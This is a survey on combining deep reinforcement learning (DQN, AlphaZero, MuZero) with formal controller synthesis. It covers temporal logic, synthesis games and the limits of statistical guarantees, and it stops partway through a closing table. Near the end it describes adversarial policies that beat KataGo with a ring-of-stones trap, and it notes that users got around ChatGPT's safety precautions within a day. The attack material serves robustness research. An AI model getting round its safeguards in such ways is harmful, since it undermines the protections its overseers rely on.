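# Deep reinforcement learning as a template for learned controllers with guarantees

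## Learned values, formal specifications and controller synthesis

A controller is the component of a system that chooses its actions, such as the program that steers a robot or the circuit that determines which of two processors may use a shared bus. Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Controller synthesis belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves facts about systems mathematically. It starts from a model of the system to be controlled (the plant) and an exact statement of acceptable behaviour (the specification), then either constructs a controller that meets the specification in every case or proves that none exists.

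Reinforcement learning can handle very large problems, but it aims for good average performance and does not guarantee that a controller meets its specification. Synthesis provides that guarantee but often runs out of time or memory before it finishes. Deep Q-Networks, which are neural networks trained to estimate how much an action is worth, appeared in 2013. Researchers in formal methods then began looking for ways to use such estimates without giving up the guarantee.

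### Markov decision processes and Q-values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

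A policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³ = 0.729. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Anyone who knows the Q-values knows an optimal policy: in each state, take the action with the largest one.

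Q-values look hard to compute, since each is an average over infinitely long futures. The Bellman optimality equation reduces the problem to a single step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in whatever state comes next. When γ is below 1, the true Q-values are the equation's only solution.

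Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with a column of five cells. The learner moves up or down among the three middle cells, s₁, s₂ and s₃ from top to bottom, and the run stops when it reaches either end cell. Moving from s₃ into the bottom cell, the goal, gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. If γ = 0, only moving down from s₃ has any value, because future rewards don't count. If γ = 1, moving up from s₂ is worth as much as moving down, because the goal remains reachable either way and delay doesn't reduce the reward. If γ = 0.9, the values of moving down from s₁, s₂ and s₃ are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the best policy is to move down from every cell.

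When the probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side of the equation over and over. Each full pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. Q-learning handles the case where the learner has only its own experience. It keeps a table with one estimate per state and action, and after each observed step from s to s′ with reward r it changes one entry:

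Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate η sets how far the entry moves towards the target. Suppose the learner in the column has reached the goal once, so that the entry for moving down from s₃ is 1 and all the others are 0. On its next run it moves down from s₂ to s₃ and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the old entry is 0. The new entry is 0.9 if η = 1 and 0.45 if η = 0.5. A later run updates the entry for s₁ in the same way, so the value spreads backwards through the table by about one cell per run.

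According to a theorem stated by Murphy, the Q-learning table converges to the true Q-values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers the learning rate in a suitable way. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound to someone who has to certify a controller, because it gives no assurance about the table after any finite amount of training. The true Q-values are also averages, so an optimal policy can still fail on some runs.

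### Specifications and temporal logic

Synthesis replaces the reward with a specification that each whole behaviour either satisfies or violates. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* treats a controller as a device that reads an endless stream of inputs and produces an endless stream of outputs. A specification is the set of acceptable infinite input-output sequences, and the controller is correct if every sequence it can produce, whatever the inputs, is in that set.

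Nobody can list infinite sequences one by one, so engineers describe the set with a formula. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

| Operator | Reading | True at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ is true at the following step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true now or at some later step |
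| G φ | always | φ is true now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that |

Take an arbiter, the circuit that shares a bus between clients. A client raises a request r and waits for a grant g. The formula G(r → F g) reads: always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant. A sequence with a request at step 3 and a grant at step 900 satisfies it. So does a sequence without any requests. With two clients, the specification also has to keep them off the bus at the same time:

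G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂)

Finkbeiner points out that an arbiter can meet this specification without looking at the requests, by granting the bus to each client in turn forever. An engineer who finds that wasteful has to add a requirement to the formula that rules it out. Synthesis guarantees the specification as written, so any gap between the formula and the engineer's intention carries over into the controller.

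The arbiter's specification combines a safety property, mutual exclusion, with a liveness property, the promise of a grant. Informally, a safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Mutual exclusion meets this definition because once two clients hold the bus together, nothing later undoes the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The promise of a grant meets this definition because the grant could still come, however long a client has waited.

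Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "No grants until the self-test has finished", written (¬g) U t, forbids early grants, which is a safety requirement, and requires the test to finish, which is a liveness requirement. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part contains every sequence whose finite prefixes can all be extended to sequences in P. The liveness part contains P and every sequence outside the safety part, so the only sequences in both parts are those of P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in it. Either the prefix can be extended to a sequence in P, or all its continuations lie outside the safety part.

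A test run stops after finitely many steps, so it can expose a safety violation but can never establish a violation of pure liveness. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, whereas a liveness proof needs some measure of remaining distance that cannot keep falling forever. Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty by setting a deadline, since "a grant within ten steps" is a safety property.

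### Automata as memory

A controller or learner has to track the formula's status while the system is running. It can do this with an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the sequence one step at a time and changes state accordingly.

An automaton for G(r → F g) needs only two states, "clear" and "waiting". It starts in clear, moves to waiting when it reads a request without a grant, and returns to clear when it reads a grant. It accepts an infinite sequence if the run visits clear infinitely often, a rule known as the Büchi condition. A run that stays in waiting forever has left a request unanswered. For a pure safety property, the rule is simply that the run must never enter a bad state.

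The plant's state may not contain the information held in the automaton's state. At a step with neither a request nor a grant, the controller can stay idle if the last request has been granted, but otherwise it must still issue a grant. The signals at that step are the same in both cases, so a policy that observes only the signals cannot distinguish them. The remedy is to work with pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the plant and q is the state of the automaton. The current pair then contains everything relevant about the past, which is the Markov property required above.

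Sometimes the controller itself needs such memory. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) gives the introductory example G(r ↔ X g), which requires a grant one step after each request and forbids any other grants after the first step. A winning controller must remember one bit, whether a request has just arrived. For the looser formula G(r → F g), the lecture slides *Program Synthesis* give a two-state controller that waits for a request and issues a grant one step later. Here the memory only helps the controller avoid unnecessary grants, since a controller that granted at every step would meet the formula without memory.

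### Synthesis as a game

The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, and J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence satisfies the specification. A winning strategy for the system is a way of choosing outputs that wins against every sequence of inputs. Finkbeiner notes that the winner of such a game needs only finite memory, so a winning strategy can always be implemented as a finite machine or a circuit.

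A specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy, which is a stronger condition than some sequence satisfying the formula. Reversing the previous example in time gives G(g ↔ X r), which requires a grant now exactly when a request will come at the next step. Many sequences satisfy this formula, but no controller can enforce it, because the environment can see the grant and then do the opposite. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) formally defines a strategy as a map from the inputs received so far to the next output, so a grant cannot depend on a request that has not yet arrived.

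To solve the game, a program draws it as a graph. A position records the state of the plant, the state of the automaton and whose turn it is. The winning region is the set of positions from which the system has a winning strategy, and the specification is realizable if the starting position belongs to it. For a safety property the computation runs backwards from failure:

1. Mark every bad position as losing.
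2. Mark a position of the environment if at least one of its moves leads to a marked position.
3. Mark a position of the system if all its moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The unmarked positions form the winning region.

General LTL formulas lead to parity games, whose winning condition is more complicated, but the idea of a winning region carries over.

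A robot on a flat roof illustrates the procedure. It can be in one of four places in a row: over the edge, on ice beside the edge, at a work site, or in a shelter. Each round, the robot moves first, and then the wind may push it one place towards the edge. The robot cannot move on the ice. At the site, it can stay and work or go to the shelter. In the shelter, it can stay or go back to the site. The specification is that the robot never goes over the edge.

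"Over the edge" is losing by definition. The ice is losing too, because the robot is stuck there and one gust will blow it over the edge. The site is safe, since the robot can go to the shelter and the wind can at worst blow it back. The shelter is safe for the same reason. So the winning region is the site and the shelter, and the winning strategy is to leave the site at once whenever the robot is there. Being in the winning region doesn't protect the robot by itself, because if it stays at the site to work, a single gust can blow it onto the ice.

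The same roof becomes a Markov decision process if a gust comes with probability 0.01 in each round, each round of work earns 1, and γ = 0.9. A robot that always works at the site has an expected return of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), about 9.2. A robot that follows the winning strategy never works and earns 0. The optimal policy is therefore to work, and a robot that follows it will eventually fall off the roof with probability 1, after about 200 rounds on average.

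A penalty for falling can fix this if its size is chosen correctly. With these numbers, it must exceed roughly 1,200. If gusts were ten times rarer, the threshold would rise to about 112,000, because discounting gives little weight to a fall that is likely to be far in the future. The game analysis needed only the fact that a gust is possible.

A probabilistic model of the environment is sometimes better than a hostile one. If a channel loses each attempt with probability one half, a controller that keeps resending a message will deliver it with probability 1. But if an adversary may drop every attempt, "the message eventually arrives" is unrealizable. The usual fix is to add an assumption to the formula, such as that the channel works infinitely often, and to require delivery only if the assumption holds. Because the guarantee depends on that assumption, anyone who accepts a synthesized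 controller should read that part of the specification first.

### The cost of an exact answer

Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n may be any polynomial in the length of the input. For n = 5 this is about 4.3 billion, and for n = 6 it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. This lower bound does not depend on an unproven conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

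*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) traces the two exponentials to two steps. The first translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for the same input and can be exponentially larger than the formula. The second makes the automaton deterministic, because each sequence of choices by the players in a game must lead to one position. This can add another exponential increase in size. According to *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), neither increase can be avoided in general.

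Typical automata are smaller than the worst case, as the two-state automaton for G(r → F g) shows. Newer translations often produce far smaller automata, and Křetínský and colleagues credit them with reviving practical interest in this route to synthesis. Other researchers restrict the logic or search only for small controllers. They have used these methods to synthesize an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, an industrial standard for on-chip communication, and a driver for an Intel ethernet controller. Finkbeiner lists both among the first real design problems within reach.

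The plant also causes state explosion. Engineers model a large plant as a set of small machines running in parallel, and each state of the plant records the state of every machine. Ten machines with four states each give 4¹⁰ combinations, about a million. Twenty give 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion, which would take up about a terabyte at one byte per state. The specification multiplies the count further. If each of the first ten machines has its own request-and-grant requirement, with its own two-state automaton, the count rises to 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion. Machines that synchronize rule out some combinations, so these figures are upper limits, but the count still usually grows exponentially with the number of machines. Tabular Q-learning has the same problem, since its table needs a row for every state.

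A program can solve a reachability game, one of the simpler games, in time proportional to the size of the graph (*Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications*, 2020). In a reachability game, one player tries to reach a target set; a safety game is the same game from the viewpoint of the opponent, who tries to prevent this. The difficulty is the size of the graph. In *Semantic Labelling and Learning for Parity Game Solving in LTL Synthesis* (Křetínský, Manta and Meggendorfer, 2019), the bottleneck is constructing the game, before solving even begins.

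But a finished controller may visit only a small part of that graph. The twenty machines have a trillion joint states in principle, and a good controller might keep them within a few hundred. A program that builds the graph piece by piece, checking after each addition whether the part built so far settles the question, can stop early if it happens to build the right part first. Finding that part early depends on judging which step to take next, and Q-values express this kind of judgement. In *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis*, Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues (2022) train a modified Deep Q-Network to choose these steps. They do not use the network as the controller, because reinforcement learning alone cannot fully guarantee the required properties. The network only chooses what the exact algorithm explores next, so poor choices can slow the search but cannot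 make its result wrong.

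## What Deep Q-Networks and AlphaZero offer, and what they leave unguaranteed

Tabular Q-learning cannot learn a video game from screen images alone, because there are far more possible images of 84 × 84 grey pixels than any table could list, and a new image would have no entry. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network Q(s, a; θ), where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each change to the weights affects the estimates for many states at once, including states that never came up in training. This makes the method useful on large problems, but it also makes training unstable, and much of DQN's design is meant to control that instability.

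### How DQN learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The input is the last four screen images, since a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The output is one Q-value per action, so a single pass through the network is enough to compare them all. The standard version of the algorithm, which the same group published in 2015, repeats these steps:

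1. Choose an action: with probability ε a random one, otherwise the one with the largest Q-value.
2. Carry it out, and store the step (s, a, r, s′) in a memory that holds the last million steps.
3. After every fourth action, draw 32 steps at random from the memory.
4. For each of them compute the target y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), or just y = r if the game ended there. Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights.
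5. Adjust θ slightly to reduce the loss, which is the average of (y − Q(s, a; θ))² over the 32 steps.
6. After every 10,000 steps, copy θ into θ⁻.

The target is the one from tabular Q-learning. What is new is the machinery around it.

Step 1 includes random actions, known as epsilon-greedy exploration, because early estimates are close to arbitrary. A learner that always took the action with the highest estimate could settle on the first one that earned a reward and never try the others. In the 2013 experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1.

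The memory in steps 2 and 3 is called experience replay. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to the present scene at the expense of everything else. The learner's estimates also affect which data it collects. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, a learner whose best action is currently "left" gets new data mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and those data in turn shape its next estimates. Drawing at random from a large memory mixes old and new situations and lets the learner use each step many times. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching replay off caused a severe drop in performance. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) draws important steps more often, with importance usually measured by the size of the error y − Q. With this change, DQN did better than with uniform draws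 on 41 of 49 games.

The older copy θ⁻, called the target network, is frozen for 10,000 steps to keep the target from shifting with each update. When a network's estimate for one state is updated, its estimate for the next state may change too. If the target is computed from that changed estimate, the learner has to keep adjusting to shifts caused by its own updates. A table doesn't have this problem, because changing one state's entry leaves the next state's entry unchanged. The 2013 algorithm had no target network and computed its targets from the current weights.

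### The Atari results

The 2013 experiments used the same network design and settings for all seven games, except for one change to the frame rate in Space Invaders. The human figure is an expert's median score after about two hours of play, and the DQN figure is an average over many games.

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
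| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and the expert on three. The games where it fell far short of the expert require long-term planning.

The 2015 experiments extended this to 49 games, with a separate training run for each. Each run used 200 million frames and took about a week on one graphics processor. Scores were scaled so that 0% is random play and 100% is a professional games tester. DQN's median score was 93.5%. The mean was 241%, but a few games such as Boxing (1,708%) and Breakout (1,327%) account for much of that. The score tables show DQN above the tester on 23 of the 49 games. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before the first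 reward.

For 2015 this was remarkable, and nothing in the theory had promised it. The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers tables.

### The deadly triad

DQN combines three features that are dangerous together, which researchers call the deadly triad. The first is function approximation, which uses a network or other formula in place of a table. The second is bootstrapping, which means that the target contains the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. The third is off-policy learning, in which the data come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. DQN is off-policy because it estimates the value of always taking the best action, while its memory contains random actions and the choices of older policies.

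A two-state example shows the danger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) takes it from earlier work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a variant. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. The learner has a single weight w and estimates the values of states 1 and 2 as w and 2w, so both estimates are correct when w = 0.

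Suppose that w starts at 1, γ = 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, and that the data contain only steps from state 1. The target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the estimate is 1, so w rises to 1.08. That also raises the estimate for state 2, and with it the next target. Every update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200. An update at state 2 would multiply w by 0.96, so w still grows if the two states are updated equally often, but it shrinks if state 2 is updated at least twice as often as state 1. Data collected by following the process would meet that condition, because the process stays in state 2 forever.

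A target network slows this growth but does not stop it. If the learner copies its weight to the target network only every 100 updates, the target stays at 1.8 until the first copy, and w cannot pass it. After that copy the limit rises to 3.24, then to 5.83, and so on.

Real networks behave better than this example suggests. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value, and any larger estimate was wrong. No run diverged without limit, but with the plain Q-learning target, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond 100. Estimates often passed a million and then returned to the possible range.

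Bootstrapping less, by adding up ten real rewards before using the learner's own estimate, cut the share of plain Q-learning runs with impossible values from 94% to 21%. Heavier prioritization in the replay memory raised the share from 52% to 77%. Larger networks played better but, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, produced impossible values more often under plain Q-learning (67% of runs, against 53% for small networks).

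Impossible value estimates generally went along with poor play, but some runs with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well, apparently because the order of the actions was preserved. Values that are ten times too large can therefore still guide a search procedure that only requires which option to try first, but they can't support an argument that requires a bound on the true value.

Theory has not caught up with DQN's success in practice. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood, and reports a provably stable variant only for the linear case, with a target network and a cap on the values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to replay and target networks, which make learning stable enough in practice. This seems a fair summary of the evidence.

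### Overestimation and Double DQN

Separately, the maximum in the target tends to make the learner overestimate values. Suppose a state has m actions, all with true value 0, and the learner's estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that, although each estimate is right on average, the largest has an expected value of (m − 1)/(m + 1). That is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for 18, the most that any of the seven games in the 2013 experiments allowed. The target passes this excess back to earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it. Because the errors differ between states, the learner misjudges which states are worth reaching, whereas raising all values by the same amount wouldn't change the policy.

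The remedy is to let one set of weights choose the action and another set value it. Double DQN uses the two sets that DQN already has:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the largest Q(s′, a′; θ)

If the current weights overrate an action by accident, the older copy may not share the mistake. With no other change, the median score on the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%, although the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. The correction is also incomplete, as *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out, because the two sets of weights are versions of the same network and are identical immediately after each copy.

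### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DQN picks a move from one pass through a network. In Go and chess, where one reply can overturn a position, programs gain a lot from looking ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined deep reinforcement learning with a look-ahead procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then removed the parts specific to Go and called the result AlphaZero.

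AlphaZero's network takes a board position s and has two outputs, known as heads. The policy head gives a probability p(a) for each move, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value head estimates the game's expected result as a number v between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), with a draw counted as 0.

The search builds a tree of positions from the current one. Each simulation walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it, adds that position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages along the path. On the way down it needs a rule for choosing moves. Silver and colleagues describe the rule in words, as a preference for moves with few visits, high probability and high value. Its usual form is to pick the move with the largest

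Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total number of simulations through position s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c = 1 and a position has had 100 simulations. Move A has 80 of them, an average value of 0.3 and probability 0.5, so it scores 0.3 + 0.5 × 10/81, about 0.36. Move C has one simulation, an average of −0.1 and probability 0.2, so it scores −0.1 + 0.2 × 10/2 = 0.9. The search therefore tries C next, although C's average is lower. If that average stays at −0.1, three more simulations of C bring its score below A's.

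After a fixed number of simulations the program plays a move according to the visit counts. Training uses the same search. The program plays both sides of a game, and records for every position the share of visits π(a) that each move received and the final result z. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss trains the value head to predict the result of the game. The second trains the policy head to match the visit shares, so the network learns to predict in one evaluation what the search took hundreds of simulations to find. The third keeps the weights small. As the network improves, it makes the search stronger, which in turn produces better training targets.

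DeepMind trained one such network per game, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate training games. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program with an evaluation function that experts had refined by hand, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, the champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. This difference probably interested people who work on search problems outside games more than the match results did, because it indicates how much searching learned guidance can save.

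AlphaZero trains its value estimate on the actual results of finished games, so unlike Q-learning, it does not bootstrap or take a maximum over noisy estimates. The Q in its search formula, which may be why people sometimes call it a form of Q-learning, is an average over simulations and not an output of the network. AlphaZero also has to know the rules, because its search tries out moves before playing them, whereas DQN needs only experience. In both methods, a network learns to estimate how a long sequence of decisions will turn out, and this estimate can replace working through all the continuations.

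### MuZero's learned model

MuZero does not need to be given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) trains three functions together. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's two heads do. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states.

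In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength without using the rules of the game in its search. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, and it beat the best earlier method, a descendant of DQN called R2D2, on 42 of them. The researchers also compared MuZero directly with Q-learning on Ms. Pacman by keeping the network, replacing the training objective with a Q-learning one and removing the search. The resulting program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They conjecture that search provides better training targets than Q-learning, whose targets are noisy and biased. One game is weak evidence for that, though the result is consistent with the findings on overestimation.

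MuZero's training requires its model's hidden states to predict rewards, values and moves, but does not require them to correspond to real states, so the model is not a plant in the sense of controller synthesis. Two situations that differ only in whether some rare safety condition holds could share a hidden state if the difference never affected the score. The model's accuracy over long horizons is also uncertain. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches about a hundred times longer than those in training, but on Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

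### Value-based learning in 2026

Much of this year's work on Q-functions deals with problems that DQN left unsolved. One is that networks that estimate Q-values have often got worse as they grew, whereas language models improve. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) investigates why this happens in transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer computes weights, called attention, that determine how much each part of the input counts. In large Q-networks, almost all the attention fell on a few parts of the input, and the estimated values became jagged. In one case, the success rate dropped from 46% to 6% as the network grew. *TQL* adds a training term that keeps attention spread out. With this term, performance rose by 43% from the smallest network (0.4 million parameters) to the largest (26 million), while the performance of earlier methods fell by 10.6% on average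 over the same range.

The program learned these simulated robot tasks from a fixed set of recordings. Its average success rate over all 25 tasks was 40%, against 34% for the best earlier method. The scaling problem therefore looks more tractable, but the controller still fails more often than it succeeds, so it is not yet dependable.

In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) observe that actions in the same state usually have similar values, but DQN learns them more or less separately. They add a final layer that multiplies the average of the network's outputs without changing the differences between them. In their example, the network outputs 3 and 1, and the layer adds twice their average, 4, to each, giving 7 and 5. One update now moves the values of all actions in the state together. The layer has no weights of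 its own, and it improved DQN's overall results on 57 Atari games while greatly reducing overestimation.

DQN's other weakness was long delays before a reward. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, a program that discovers its own options, which are skills that last many steps, such as crossing a room. It derives them from how the screen changes over time, so it needs no reward to get started. On ten of the hardest Atari games, it achieved the best results of any program that learns from a single stream of play, with large gains on Montezuma's Revenge. Wayfarer still uses replay, a target network and the double Q-learning target.

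Anyone planning a large training run would also like to predict its result. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) fitted formulas to small runs and used them to predict runs with up to a hundred times more computation. The study used an actor-critic method, in which a separate network chooses the actions, so its numbers don't apply to DQN. Average return was hard to extrapolate because it can stay flat and then jump. A rating based on how often one trained program outscores another was much more predictable. The formulas guided a run that set a record of 54.0% on Craftax, a demanding survival game, but Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment.

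### What a high average leaves open

All the results so far are averages over the particular games played in the experiments, and they can change a lot when the conditions change. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver also tested DQN from 100 starting points per game taken from a human expert's play, with a longer time limit. DQN's median score was 47.5% under these conditions, compared with 93.5% from the usual start. Double DQN did better, at 88.4%.

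Go provides the clearest case of a strong program with an exploitable weakness. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero and plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, held KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversarial policy won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs can beat it, but it defeats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo fails to detect until it is too late to save the stones. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. More search made the attack harder, but it still won most games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

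*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences against this attack: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap, alternating many rounds of attack and retraining, and replacing the network with a transformer. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but new adversaries trained against each defended program won roughly 80 to 90% of their games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring. This is discouraging for attempts to reach a guarantee by patching failures one at a time, especially as Go has exact rules and the defenders knew what kind of attack to expect.

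The training objective helps to explain why such weaknesses persist. Write V(π, σ) for the average result of policy π against opponent σ, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Training improves the average of V(π, σ) over the opponents met in training, which in self-play are copies of the program itself, whereas a guarantee concerns the minimum over all opponents. Suppose the program always loses when it meets a certain trap, which arises in one self-play game out of 100,000. Fixing this weakness would raise the average result by at most 2/100,000, so the training signal to fix it is weak, even though an opponent who can force the trap would win every game.

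Self-play makes this worse in one respect. If neither copy of the program has learned to set the trap, the position never comes up, so no game result corrects the network's evaluation of it. The search may not catch the mistake either, because it relies on the same network to decide where to look. Under the selection formula with c = 1, a move with probability 0.001 and a starting value of 0, competing against a move worth 0.3, is first tried only after about 90,000 simulations. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games. Plaat contrasts this with the older minimax search, which tries every move because an attack may hide behind one that looks harmless.

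Test matches don't provide a guarantee either. If a program plays 100 games without a loss, its true loss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to the opponent in the test, and the adversary is a different opponent, chosen after the program is finished.

A perfect Go player would have no such weaknesses, so in Go they come from the approximation. In other problems, the objective itself causes the failure. The robot on the icy roof fell off even though it had exact values and an optimal policy, because the reward for the work it did before falling exceeded the penalty for the fall. Some later methods therefore change what the network learns to estimate. A deep Q-learning method for LTL synthesis replaces the sum of rewards with a worst-case value, and proof cost networks estimate how much work it would take to prove that a position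 is won.

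## Deciding what to guarantee and where to put the network

Before choosing a method, anyone building a controller with a neural network must decide how strong a claim the finished controller has to support and what the network may determine. Both decisions depend on how much the builder knows about the plant.

### Four strengths of claim

The strongest claim is that the specification holds however the environment behaves. A winning strategy supports this claim, as with the roof robot that always leaves the work site at once.

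A weaker claim is that the specification holds with probability at least p, which requires a probabilistic model. If a channel loses each attempt with probability 0.5, independently of the others, a controller that sends a message ten times delivers it with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 0.999. If the true loss rate is 0.8, the delivery probability drops to about 0.89.

Builders who don't know the probabilities can estimate a failure rate from samples and state a bound with a given statistical confidence. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. After 1,000 clean runs, the builder can claim with 95% confidence that q is below about 0.3%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure, and concludes that its failure rate is probably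 below one in a million miles. The confidence in that bound is 63%, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of a clean million miles. Reaching 95% takes three million clean miles. The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same. It could fail if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. Samples alone can't support such a bound for many LTL formulas, which concern infinite runs.

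The weakest claim is that the specification held in tests. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, which is a search for a run that violates the specification. Falsification can prove a controller wrong by finding one such run, but it can't prove the controller correct if it finds none. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day.

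### Four places for the network

The network can occupy four places, and each supports different claims.

| Place of the network | What the builder must know about the plant | Cost of a bad network | Strongest possible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guides an exact algorithm | A complete model | Time and memory | Holds against every environment behaviour, or no controller exists |
| Proposes a candidate to a checker | A complete model | A rejected candidate | Whatever the checker can prove |
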